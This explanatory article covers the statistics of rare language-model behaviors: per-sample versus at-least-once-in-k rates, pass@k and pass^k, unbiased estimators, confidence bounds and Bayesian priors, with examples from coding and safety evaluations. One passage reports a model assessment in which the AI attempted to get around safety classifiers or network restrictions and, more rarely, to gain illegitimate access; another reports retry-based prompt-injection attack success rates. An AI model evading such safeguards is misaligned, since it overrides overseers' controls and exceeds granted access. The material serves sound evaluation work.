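# Per-sample rates and at-least-once-in-k rates for rare AI model behaviors

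## Two ways to count a rare behavior

The per-sample rate and the at-least-once rate both measure how often a language model does something it rarely does, such as answering a harmful request it nearly always refuses or solving a problem it nearly always gets wrong. The per-sample rate, p, is the probability that a single response shows the behavior. The at-least-once rate is the probability that at least one of k responses shows it. A behavior that appears in one response in a thousand has a per-sample rate of 0.1%. For the same model and prompt, its at-least-once rate is about 9.5% over 100 responses and about 63% over 1,000.

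Evaluators of code-writing models have reported both kinds of figure for years. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one try at each, and 70.2% with 100 tries at each, counting a problem as solved if any try worked. The paper's measure, pass@k, is the at-least-once rate for solving a task, averaged over tasks. Safety evaluators can use the same measure when the "success" is a harmful answer, though a higher rate is then worse.

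### Prompts, samples and judges

A language model builds its response from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software running it draws one token according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026, *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*). One prompt has a great many possible responses, most of them very improbable. An unusual token early on can change everything after it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compared repeated runs of coding agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. Runs on the same task often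 diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to different solution strategies.

Evaluators can try to remove the randomness by setting the temperature, which controls how widely the draw spreads over less likely tokens, to zero. The software then always picks the most likely token, but the same prompt still often produces different responses. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation mainly to server load. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers, which slightly changes the sums. The effect is large enough to matter for scores. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran one agent ten times on the same 500 tasks at temperature zero, the share of tasks it solved ranged from 18.2% to 21.4%.

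A sample is one response from a model to one prompt or, for an agent, one complete run at the task. "Attempt" and "trial" are common synonyms, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "trial". *Scoring Metrics*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, instead uses "sample" for a row of the dataset, in effect a prompt, and "epoch" for each repeat. A log with 500 samples and 10 epochs therefore holds 5,000 samples as defined here.

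A prompt set is the collection of prompts that an evaluator tests, and a judge is the program, model or person that decides whether a sample shows the behavior. Unit tests can judge code, but harmful content usually needs a reader, which at scale is usually another model. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested 876 harmful requests on four small open models, drew 20 responses to each request from each model, and used another model to judge every response as a refusal, partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 draws. Those draws spanned four temperatures, which explains some of the variation, but even five draws at a single temperature received differing labels on roughly 5% to 24% of requests. The judge also causes some of the differences. Two judge models disagreed on 10.9% of the responses they both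 labeled, which is a large share when the behavior being measured has a rate of 0.1%.

### From one sample to k samples

For a given prompt, model and settings, the per-sample rate p is a fixed number, the share of responses that would show the behavior if someone sampled forever. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls p the elicitation probability of a query. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) calls it the failure probability, and calls 1 − p the reliability. Evaluators can't observe p directly, so they estimate it as c/n, where n is the number of responses sampled and c is the number the judge marks as showing the behavior.

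The at-least-once rate follows from p in three steps, and it is easiest to start from the opposite event. A single sample avoids the behavior with probability 1 − p. If the samples are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not alter the chances of the next, then two samples both avoid it with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and k samples all avoid it with probability (1 − p)^k. Either all k samples avoid the behavior or at least one shows it, so

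P(at least once in k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1%, the chance that 100 samples all avoid the behavior is 0.999^100, or 90.5%, so the chance of at least one occurrence is 9.5%. For 1,000 samples, these chances are 36.8% and 63.2%. The chance of at least one occurrence passes 50% at the 693rd sample, since 0.999^k falls to one half at k = ln(0.5)/ln(0.999) = 692.8. It takes 2,995 samples to reach 95%, and the chance never reaches 100%. People tend to underestimate these numbers, guessing 500 samples for even odds and 1,000 for certainty.

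The same arithmetic applies to desirable behaviors. Chen and colleagues report per-sample success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 for three of their problems. The probability of solving the second problem at least once in 10 tries is about 84%, and the probability of solving the hardest at least once in 100 tries is about 39%.

The formula assumes that the samples are independent and that the per-sample rate is for a single prompt. Independence is a reasonable assumption when the same prompt is sent repeatedly in fresh conversations, but a poor one when an attacker reads each refusal and rewrites the request. Most published rates are averages over a set of prompts, and if the prompts have different rates, the formula can't convert their average into an at-least-once-in-k rate.

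### The shortcut kp

For small numbers there is a quicker route: multiply. One hundred samples at 0.1% each give 10%, close to the exact 9.5%. The expansion of the formula explains both why this works and when it stops:

1 − (1 − p)^k = kp − [k(k − 1)/2]p² + …

When kp is small, the first term dominates. The second is roughly (kp)²/2, so the shortcut overstates the answer by a fraction of about kp/2, which is half a percent of the true value at k = 10 and about 5% at k = 100. At k = 1,000 the shortcut gives 100%, but the true value is 63.2%. At k = 2,000 it gives 200%, which is impossible for a probability. It overstates the answer because it counts every occurrence, so a batch of samples that contains the behavior twice adds two to the tally instead of one.

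| Samples, k | Expected count, kp | At least once | None in k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| 693 | 0.693 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63.2% | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

The expected number of occurrences in k samples is exactly kp, however large kp is. At a rate of 0.1%, a batch of 1,000 samples contains one occurrence on average, but about 37% of such batches contain none, 37% contain exactly one, and 26% contain two or more. An evaluator who draws 1,000 samples and sees no occurrences has therefore not shown that the rate is below one in a thousand.

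Broadwater describes the usual safety benchmark as broad, with many prompts and one to three responses to each, and argues for depth, with many responses to the same prompt. If a behavior occurs in 0.1% of responses to a prompt, three samples have about a 0.3% chance of showing it at least once.

### All k: pass^k and its mirror image

Sometimes all k responses have to be good, not just one. For this case, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k ("pass hat k") in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents. Pass^k is the chance that all k independent trials at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. For a single task with success probability θ, it is θ^k (*One Success Isn't Reliability*, 2026). In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a probability of 0.75^3, or about 42%, of succeeding in all three of its trials.

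Now let "success" mean that a response is safe. Its probability is 1 − p, and pass^k becomes (1 − p)^k, the quantity already met on the way to the at-least-once rate. Hence the identity that ties the measures together:

P(all k responses are safe) = 1 − P(at least one of k is unsafe)

The two sides of the identity describe the same event, so it holds even when samples are not independent. It also holds for averages over a prompt set, because it holds for each prompt. It therefore applies more generally than the formula with p in it. If a vendor reports that a model stayed safe through all 100 attempts on 90.5% of prompts, and a critic reports that at least one of 100 attempts broke it on 9.5% of prompts, they have reported the same result.

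The identity pairs pass^k for success with pass@k for failure, because the opposite of "all succeed" is "at least one fails". Pass@k and pass^k for the same kind of success do not add up to 100%. One agent tested by Bjarnason and colleagues had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Five runs at a task therefore include at least one failure 84.5% of the time and no successes 47.1% of the time. The difference, 37.4%, is the share of cases with both successes and failures, where a single run would have shown only one or the other.

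### Which quantity fits which question

If a person asks a chatbot one question and reads one answer, the per-sample rate is their chance of seeing the behavior. In *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024) accept one-sample performance as the main measure for chatbots because users dislike waiting.

An attacker can usually try again and needs to succeed only once, so the at-least-once rate is the appropriate measure. For a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate at k (ASR@k) is the share of requests for which at least one of k attempts gets a harmful answer. Tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, can use the same count. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports such a test of a 2025 Anthropic model, in which strong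 attacks got through 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Which of these rates matters depends on how much money or effort a retry takes and on whether anyone notices the earlier attempts.

A company that serves many users has two questions. If the harms add up, as with rude or mistaken answers, it needs the expected count. In its assessment of the model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts at illegitimate access, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At exactly 0.01%, a million completions would contain 100 of them. The at-least-once rate is useless at that scale, being 100% to more than forty decimal places. It becomes the right quantity when a single occurrence would be a catastrophe. For that case Jones and colleagues define an aggregate risk over n different queries,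 each answered once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Here each query has its own rate. If all the rates are equal, the expression reduces to the earlier formula. The expected count is the sum p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

This is also why small tests miss behaviors that appear in large deployments. Suppose a behavior has a rate of one in a million. A test of 1,000 responses has a 0.1% chance of containing it, a service that gives a million answers has a 63% chance of producing it at least once, and one that gives a billion will produce about a thousand cases on average. Finding such behaviors by plain sampling takes a lot of compute. *PosteriorBench* (2026) drew 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts, a billion in all, from a very small model to collect genuine examples of seven behaviors, including a profane word or a Chinese character in the response.

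An agent that handles refunds or bookings must succeed every time, so the all-k figure applies. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, Yao and colleagues found that an agent built on GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in 2024, succeeded about 61% of the time on one trial but only about 25% of the time on all eight of eight trials. The drop would be much steeper if every task were equally hard. For a 99% chance of 1,000 runs without a failure, the per-run failure rate has to be about 0.001%, a hundred times lower than in the worked case.

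For a single prompt with independent samples, these rates are all functions of p and k, so anyone who knows p can compute the others for any k. None of them is the true rate that the others approximate. An at-least-once rate is nearly meaningless without its k, because the 0.1% behavior has an at-least-once rate of 9.5%, 63% or 99.995% when k is 100, 1,000 or 10,000. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, treats pass@k as an upper bound on performance and pass^k as a lower bound. This is sensible for skills, but for harmful behavior the at-least-once rate is the pessimistic measure and the every-time rate is the optimistic one.

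The choice between per-sample and at-least-once-in-k rates can change which model scores higher. Wang and colleagues compared the base version of the code model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite with a version trained further to follow instructions. The instruction-trained version solved far more problems with one sample each, but the base model overtook it as k grew. They saw the same pattern in many of the models and benchmarks they tried, though not all. Such a reversal requires a set of prompts with different rates. On a single prompt with independent samples, the model with the higher per-sample rate p also has the higher at-least-once-in-k rate, because 1 − (1 − p)^k rises with p for any k.

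## Estimating the at-least-once rate from a batch of samples

The most direct way to measure an at-least-once rate is to make k attempts at each prompt and record whether any of them worked. Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019), in *SPoC*, did roughly this with a system that turned line-by-line descriptions of programs into C++ code. The system got about 25% of test programs right with one trial and 44.7% within 100 trials. It worked through candidate programs in order of probability and used compiler errors to decide what to try next, so the trials were not random samples. Chen and colleagues applied the measure to random samples from a language model, under the name pass@k.

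For a single prompt, k samples show only whether the behavior occurred at least once, so a prompt with a true at-least-once rate of 20% scores either 0% or 100%. Chen and colleagues noted that scores computed this way can vary a lot. They instead drew 200 samples per problem for values of k up to 100, counted the correct ones, and calculated the share of all possible groups of k samples that would contain at least one correct sample.

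### Averaging over every group of k

Suppose an evaluator has drawn n = 1,000 responses to one prompt, and c = 2 of them are hits, meaning that they show the behavior. The question is how likely at least one hit is in k = 100 attempts. Any 100 of the 1,000 responses would have served as a trial run of 100 attempts. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n. There are C(1,000, 100) possible groups, and a group misses the behavior only if all its members come from the 998 responses without it, which leaves C(998, 100) groups. In general, the share of groups with at least one hit is

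1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

This estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repeated batches equals the true rate. Any one group, chosen without looking at the results, consists of k independent samples, so it contains a hit with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The estimate is the fraction of all groups that contain a hit, so its expected value is that same probability. The groups overlap heavily, but overlap does not change the expected value of an average. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) identifies the estimate as a U-statistic, which is a quantity computed on every subset of a fixed size and then averaged.

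Chen and colleagues prove the same thing by algebra. The number of hits in n independent samples follows the binomial distribution, so the expected share of groups with no hits is

Σ [C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)] × C(n, c) p^c (1 − p)^(n − c)

where the sum runs over c from 0 to n − k, because with more hits than that no group can avoid them all. Writing out the factorials shows that C(n − c, k) × C(n, c) / C(n, k) equals C(n − k, c). Taking (1 − p)^k outside the sum then leaves

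(1 − p)^k × Σ C(n − k, c) p^c (1 − p)^(n − k − c)

The remaining sum is the total probability of a binomial distribution with n − k trials, so it equals 1. The expected share of groups with no hits is therefore (1 − p)^k, as required.

Both arguments assume independent samples with a fixed per-sample rate. When each attempt builds on the last, a random group of attempts does not resemble a real run.

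Computing the formula directly is awkward because C(1,000, 100) has 140 digits, and larger batches exceed what ordinary floating-point numbers can hold. Most of the factors cancel, however, which leaves a product with one term per hit:

```python
def at_least_once(n, c, k):
    if not 0 <= k <= n:
        raise ValueError("k must be between 0 and n")
    miss = 1.0
    for i in range(n - c + 1, n + 1):
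        miss *= 1 - k / i
    return 1 - miss
```

If we choose 100 of the 1,000 positions in the batch and then place the two hits at random, the first hit falls outside the chosen positions with probability 1 − 100/1,000. If it does, the second falls outside them with probability 1 − 100/999. The product, 0.810, is the probability that both hits fall outside, so the estimated at-least-once rate is 19.0%.

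### One hit, k = n, and k above n

With a single hit, the product has one term, so the estimate is exactly k/n. One hit in 1,000 samples gives 10% at k = 100, 50% at k = 500 and 100% at k = 1,000. The estimated curve is a straight line, which reflects how little can be learned about the rate from one hit. The true curve bends unless the behavior is certain or impossible.

At k = n, the only group is the whole batch, so the estimate is 1 if the batch contains a hit and 0 if it does not. This is the same yes-or-no result as the simple method of making k attempts per prompt.

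When k exceeds n, there are no groups of k samples to average over, so the formula is undefined. No other formula based on c can give an unbiased estimate either. The expected value of anything computed from c is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while 1 − (1 − p)^k has degree k, so the two cannot be equal for every p. Estimating the at-least-once rate for such k means forecasting it with a model of the rates.

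### Why the plug-in estimate is too low

A more obvious approach replaces p with the observed share c/n in 1 − (1 − p)^k. With two hits in 1,000 samples and k = 100, this plug-in estimate is 1 − 0.998^100, or 18.1%, compared with 19.0% from the formula above. At k = 1,000, the plug-in estimate is 86.5% and the formula above gives 100%.

The plug-in estimate is too low on average because the at-least-once rate is a concave function of p: it rises steeply at first and then flattens. Suppose the true rate is 0.2%, so that a batch of 1,000 contains two hits on average. A batch with one hit and a batch with three hits are equally far off, in opposite directions, and the average of their shares is exactly right. At k = 100, however, their plug-in estimates are 9.5% and 26.0%, which average 17.7%, below the true 18.1%. The extra hit raises the estimate by less than the missing hit lowers it. When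 the bias is small, its size is about

½ k(k − 1)(1 − p)^(k − 2) × p(1 − p)/n

so it grows quickly with k and shrinks as n grows. Chen and colleagues offer another way to see it. The plug-in estimate corresponds to drawing k samples from the batch with replacement, so that the same response can turn up twice, and a repeated response cannot supply a new hit.

The plug-in estimate is biased because it raises one noisy estimate to a power. *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026), a comparison of debugging interfaces for coding agents, uses an at-least-once measure for a portfolio of k different agents that each make one run. It multiplies the observed failure shares of the k agents and subtracts the product from 1. This estimate is unbiased, despite its plug-in form, because each share comes from a separate batch. The shares are therefore independent, and the expected value of their product is the product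 of their expected values.

The two estimates compare as follows for one prompt with a true rate of 0.2% and batches of 1,000 samples. The standard deviation, in percentage points, measures how much an estimate typically varies from batch to batch.

| k | True rate | Unbiased: average | Unbiased: standard deviation | Plug-in: average | Plug-in: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.1% | 18.1% | 11.6 | 17.4% | 11.2 |
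| 500 | 63.2% | 63.2% | 29.6 | 54.5% | 27.4 |
| 1,000 | 86.5% | 86.5% | 34.2 | 71.8% | 31.2 |

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise, and in some batches it is further from the truth than the plug-in estimate. At k = 1,000, a batch with exactly two hits gives a plug-in estimate of 86.5%, which happens to equal the true rate, and an unbiased estimate of 100%. The unbiased estimate is right on average only because 86.5% of batches contain a hit and give an estimate of 100%, while the rest give 0%.

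For a single prompt, the choice between the two estimators matters little because the noise is much larger than the bias. It matters more for an average over many prompts, because averaging reduces the noise but not the bias. With 1,000 prompts like this one, the standard error at k = 100 falls below 0.4 points, but the plug-in estimate is still 0.8 points too low.

The bias also makes comparisons unfair when batch sizes differ. If one laboratory draws 200 samples per prompt and another draws 1,000, their plug-in estimates for this prompt at k = 100 will average 14.6% and 17.4%, even though they are testing the same model. Chen and colleagues found that the bias does not fully disappear even when n is more than five times k.

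For the all-k rate, the plug-in estimate is instead too high on average, because θ^k, the probability that k attempts all succeed, is convex in θ. If an agent succeeds in 15 of 20 trials, the plug-in estimate of pass^3 is 0.75^3, or 42.2%. The unbiased estimate is the share of groups of three trials that contain only successes, C(15, 3)/C(20, 3), or 39.9%.

### How much two hits can tell

The standard deviation of 11.6 points is large relative to the true value of 18.1% because the number of hits varies widely between batches. A behavior that averages two hits per batch will often produce none, one or four. Converting the per-sample estimate into a rate over 100 attempts adds no evidence about p.

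*One Success Isn't Reliability* gives the exact standard error of the unbiased estimate. For each possible count c, square the estimate that this count would produce and multiply by the probability of the count. Add up the results, subtract the square of the true value, and take the square root. For large batches there is a simpler approximation:

standard error ≈ k(1 − p)^(k − 1) × √(p(1 − p)/n)

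The first factor is the slope of the at-least-once curve, and the second is the standard error of c/n. *MaP* (2025), a paper on evaluating models during training, uses this formula, and the general theory of U-statistics in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* leads to the same expression. In the worked case, the formula gives 11.6 points at k = 100, which is correct to one decimal place. At k = 1,000 it gives 19 points when the true figure is 34, so it is unreliable when k is close to n.

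*MaP* concludes that estimating pass@k from many samples gives a far lower variance than a single yes-or-no trial. That is true for common behaviors or small k, but it can fail for rare behaviors when k is large. The ratio of the estimate's variance to the single trial's is about k²(1 − p)^(2k − 2)/n. For p = 0.2%, k = 100 and n = 1,000, this ratio is nearly 7, so the estimate from many samples has the higher variance.

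The number of samples needed per prompt depends on how many prompts the evaluator averages over. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends drawing at least two to four times k samples per problem, assuming that every problem has the per-sample rate that makes the estimate noisiest. On a benchmark of 974 programming problems, the resulting 95% margin of error was 1.4 or 2.0 percentage points, depending on the setting. Most of that precision comes from averaging over the problems. For a single problem, the margin would be about 31 times wider, or 44 to 62 points, so the advice doesn't help an evaluator find out whether a particular harmful request can get through.

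These margins cover only the randomness of sampling on a fixed set of prompts. To support a claim about other prompts of the same kind, they must also account for the choice of prompts. *One Success Isn't Reliability* does this for its one-attempt scores by resampling whole tasks, keeping each task's 20 outcomes together.

A smooth curve can also make the estimates look more precise than they are. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that estimates for different values of k from the same samples are not independent and have different variances. For a single prompt, the whole curve depends on one number, c. If the batch contains one hit too many by chance, the estimate is too high at every k below the point where it reaches 100%.

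### Carrying an interval through the formula

For one prompt, the clearest way to show the uncertainty is to find an interval for p and convert both ends to at-least-once rates. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval excludes values of p that the data make implausible. With c = 2 hits in n = 1,000 samples, its lower end is the rate at which two or more hits would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper end is the rate at which two or fewer would. The 95% interval for p is therefore 0.024% to 0.72%.

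Because 1 − (1 − p)^k always rises with p, putting the two ends into the formula gives a valid 95% interval for the at-least-once rate:

| k | At-least-once rate, lower end | At-least-once rate, upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.024% | 0.72% |
| 100 | 2.4% | 51.5% |
| 1,000 | 21.5% | 99.9% |

At k = 100, the evaluator can place the rate between roughly 2% and 52%. The difference between 18.1% and 19.0% is trivial compared with that range. Like the formula, the conversion applies to one prompt at a time.

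A common shortcut is the normal approximation, which takes the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many observations tend towards a bell curve. Here the interval for p runs from −0.08% to 0.48%. The lower end is impossible, and the upper end converts to 38% at k = 100 instead of 51.5%. With no hits, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that such intervals are usually much too narrow on small benchmarks, and its full title gives the minimum as a few hundred datapoints. For rare behaviors the minimum should be higher, because the number of hits matters more than the number of samples, and two hits in 1,000 samples are still too few.

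### When nothing happens

Safety tests often end with no hits. Both the unbiased estimate and the plug-in estimate are then 0% for every k up to n, and neither gives any sense of how large the rate might still be. An upper bound is more useful. If the per-sample rate is p, then a clean run of n samples has probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the largest rate that the run has not ruled out at 95% confidence:

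upper bound on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln(0.05), or 2.996, rounded up. This approximation, called the rule of three, is standard in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons for complications they have not yet seen, if there are more than 30 patients. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its role in drug regulation and notes that it can make an unobserved side effect seem more common than it is. This is because the rule gives an upper bound, not an estimate of the likely rate.

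Converting this bound to k attempts gives

upper bound on the at-least-once rate = 1 − 0.05^(k/n)

After 1,000 clean samples, the bound is 3.0% for 10 attempts, 25.9% for 100 attempts and 95% for 1,000. Whenever k equals n, the exponent is 1 and the bound is 95%, whether n is ten or a million. A behavior with a rate of about 3/n had a 5% chance of not appearing in the first run, so it has a 95% chance of appearing in another run of the same length.

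To make a strong claim about k attempts, an evaluator therefore needs far more than k samples. Keeping the bound on the at-least-once rate to 5% takes about 58 clean samples per attempt, or 5,800 samples for a claim about 100 attempts. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) solves the exact bound for the sample size to plan clinical trials. In its example, up to 31% of patients on a cancer drug lose some hearing. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none loses hearing, researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate is now below 31%. For a language model, showing with 95% confidence that a behavior's per-sample rate p is below 0.1% takes 2,995 clean samples. The same number of samples gives a 95% chance of seeing a behavior at least once if its rate is exactly 0.1%.

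### The Bayesian alternative

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate of the average per-sample success rate. They object that pass@k gives unstable rankings of models when samples are few, and that its uncertainty is hard to compute. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the evaluator believes about a rate before seeing data. Updating the prior with the data gives a posterior, which describes what to believe afterwards.

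The method's default prior is uniform, meaning that every success rate from 0% to 100% is treated as equally likely for each question before testing. After c successes in n trials, the posterior mean is (c + 1)/(n + 2), as if the evaluator had already seen one success and one failure. The method averages these means over the questions. It also computes a standard deviation with an exact formula and uses it to construct a credible interval, a range that contains the true average with a stated probability. When answers fall into more than two categories, the method uses a Dirichlet prior, which covers several probabilities that add up to 1, and the evaluator assigns a weight to each category. A safety test could use this version to score responses as unsafe, borderline or safe.

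With a uniform prior and the same number of trials for every model, this method ranks models the same way the plain success rate does, because the posterior mean is a fixed amount plus a fixed positive multiple of the observed average. The method adds an interval for each model and a rule to declare no winner when the intervals overlap.

Hariri and colleagues tested the stability of the rankings in simulation and on real models. In the simulation, 11 sets of 30 biased coins represented models answering 30 questions, with average success rates from 23% to 73%. Rankings by the Bayesian estimate approached the true order in fewer trials than rankings by pass@2, pass@4 or pass@8. Models with similar success rates were still hard to rank: for two with true rates of 60.8% and 62.1%, the Bayesian estimate gave the right order only 83.7% of the time after 80 trials per question. Reaching about 95%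 took 199 trials.

For the real test, they ran 11 language models 80 times on each problem from four mathematics contests. They then resampled those runs to measure how many trials a ranking needed to match the final 80-trial order and stay there. On two of the contests, the Bayesian ranking needed 44.2 and 27.1 trials on average, compared with about 69.5 and 48.5 for the best pass@k ranking. On a third, the 2025 AIME, even the Bayesian ranking did not reliably settle within 80 trials.

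### What a prior does to a rare behavior

A uniform prior does little harm when success rates are between 23% and 73%, but it can dominate the estimate for rare behaviors. Suppose a test samples 80 responses to each of 100 harmful prompts, and all 8,000 responses are safe. The posterior mean for each prompt is 1/82, so the estimated average rate of harmful responses is 1.2%, and the method's formula gives a 95% interval of about 1.0% to 1.5%. Yet 8,000 safe responses rule out an average rate above about 0.04% at 95% confidence, so this narrow interval is almost certainly wrong. The error comes from the prior, which in effect adds one imaginary harmful response per prompt, or 100 in total.

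Choosing a different neutral-looking prior does not solve the problem. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, compared several priors that statisticians use to express ignorance. They found that when an event has not yet happened, these priors can give very different answers. One alternative, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%. For a single prompt with no hits in 1,000 samples, the probability of at least one hit in the next k samples depends heavily on which of the two the evaluator chose:

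| k | 95% upper bound | Probability, uniform prior | Probability, Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 25.9% | 9.1% | 4.7% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 50% | 29% |

If k grows along with n, the probabilities in the last row stay near 50% and 29% however large the test is.

Winkler and colleagues conclude that evaluators should use a prior that reflects what they know. Their example is a new contrast agent for medical imaging that has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. But the old agent caused reactions in 0.15% of patients, and a prior built around that figure gives an estimate of 0.022%, with a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.11%. They also warn that using an upper bound is not always cautious. If a screening test has never given a false positive, assuming the highest plausible false-positive rate makes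 a new positive result look less serious than it is. The same would apply to an automated monitor that flags dangerous model behavior.

For language models, the natural source of such a prior is an earlier version of the same model. Hariri and colleagues simulated this by adding results from old models to those of slightly altered new ones. A few old trials per question improved the early rankings. Using 16 helped at first but made the rankings worse as new trials came in. For rare behaviors, a prior built from thousands of clean responses can also hide a real change. If the old model gave 1,000 clean responses and the new one gives two hits in 1,000, pooling them with equal weight halves the apparent rate.

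### What defenders of pass@k can answer

The strongest objection to *Don't Pass@k* is that the real test defined the "correct" order of the models by average success over all 80 trials, which is pass@1. A method that estimates pass@1 from fewer trials will naturally approach that order faster than one that estimates pass@8. If two models change places between one attempt and eight, a perfect pass@8 ranking would count as a failure in this experiment. The results are good evidence that pass@8 is a poor way to estimate pass@1, but not that it is a poor measure of what happens in eight attempts, which is what matters when an attacker can keep trying.

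Hariri and colleagues write that the variance of pass@k has no closed form and requires resampling, but defenders can also point to *One Success Isn't Reliability*, which gives an exact formula for a single task. Bayesian methods also work for pass@k. An evaluator can average 1 − (1 − p)^k over the posterior for the per-sample rate p, and the software that Hariri and colleagues released with their paper includes a credible interval for pass@k. The result depends on the prior. With two hits in 1,000 samples and k = 100, a uniform prior gives 24.9% and a Jeffreys prior gives 21.2%, both above the unbiased estimate of 19.0%.

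The criticism holds for common behaviors. If one model solves a question 30% of the time and another solves it 40% of the time, their pass@8 rates are 94% and 98%, so most of the difference has disappeared and noise can easily reverse the order. This compression is slight for rare behaviors. Per-sample rates of 0.1% and 0.2% become 0.8% and 1.6% at k = 8, so the second is still almost exactly twice the first.

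## Why an average rate cannot be converted

Putting a rate averaged over many prompts into 1 − (1 − p)^k can give a badly wrong answer. For the coding agent with a pass@1 of 34.4%, the formula predicts that five runs will solve 87.9% of tasks at least once, but Bjarnason and colleagues measured 52.9%. The formula overestimates because the agent solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, and extra runs add little in either case.

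How far wrong the conversion goes depends on how the rates are spread. In each of these four prompt sets the mean per-sample rate is 1%:

| Per-sample rates in the set | At least once in 100 attempts, averaged over prompts |
|---|---|
| Every prompt at 1% | 63.4% |
| Half the prompts at 2%, the rest at 0% | 43.4% |
| One prompt in ten at 10%, the rest at 0% | 10.0% |
| One prompt in a hundred at 100%, the rest at 0% | 1.0% |

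A test that draws one response per prompt gives 1% on average for all four sets, so it cannot distinguish them. In the last set, retrying does not change the result, because one prompt always shows the behavior and the others never do.

### The inequality

The true at-least-once rate is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over the prompts, where p is each prompt's per-sample rate. If m is the mean of p over the prompts, the true rate is at most 1 − (1 − m)^k. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because 1 − (1 − p)^k is a concave (downward-curving) function of p, and the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average.

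The proof is short. The chance that all k attempts miss, (1 − p)^k, is a convex function of p, so its graph lies on or above any of its tangent lines. The tangent at p = m gives

(1 − p)^k ≥ (1 − m)^k − k(1 − m)^(k − 1) × (p − m)

Averaging both sides over the prompts removes the last term, because the average of p − m is zero. The average chance of k misses is therefore at least (1 − m)^k, and subtracting both sides from 1 gives the result. For k of 2 or more, the two sides are equal only if every prompt has the same rate.

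The average at-least-once rate also has a lower limit, m. The first attempt alone succeeds with probability p, so k attempts succeed at least once with probability p or more, and averaging these probabilities gives at least m. The table's first and last rows reach the two limits. For a mean of 1% and k = 1,000, the limits are 1% and 99.996%, so the mean alone barely constrains the at-least-once rate.

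*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls the shortfall a "correlation tax" and notes that it can only grow when the rates spread further apart around the same mean. If the rates vary only slightly, the shortfall is about

½ k(k − 1)(1 − m)^(k − 2) × (variance of p across prompts)

If per-prompt rates have a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, converting the mean at k = 100 overstates the average at-least-once rate by only 0.7 percentage points. The error is also small when k is so small that kp is well below 1 even for the prompt with the highest rate p. The at-least-once rate is then close to kp for every prompt, so its average is close to km, where m is the mean rate.

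Unlike the bias of the plug-in estimate, this shortfall does not shrink as the evaluator draws more samples. A million samples per prompt would give a very precise estimate of the mean, but converting that mean would still give the wrong at-least-once-in-k rate.

The error goes the other way for the all-k rate. The average of θ^k is at least the k-th power of the average θ, so converting a mean success rate makes an agent look less reliable than it is. The agent with a 34.4% success rate would succeed in all five runs only 0.5% of the time if every task were equally hard, but it did so 15.5% of the time.

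### Retries of one prompt and draws of fresh prompts

The formula 1 − (1 − m)^k gives the exact chance of at least one hit in k attempts if each attempt uses a new prompt, drawn at random and independently from the same set. Each attempt then has the same overall chance of a hit, m, and the attempts are independent, however much the rates vary across prompts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives this result separately from the one for repeated attempts at a single request.

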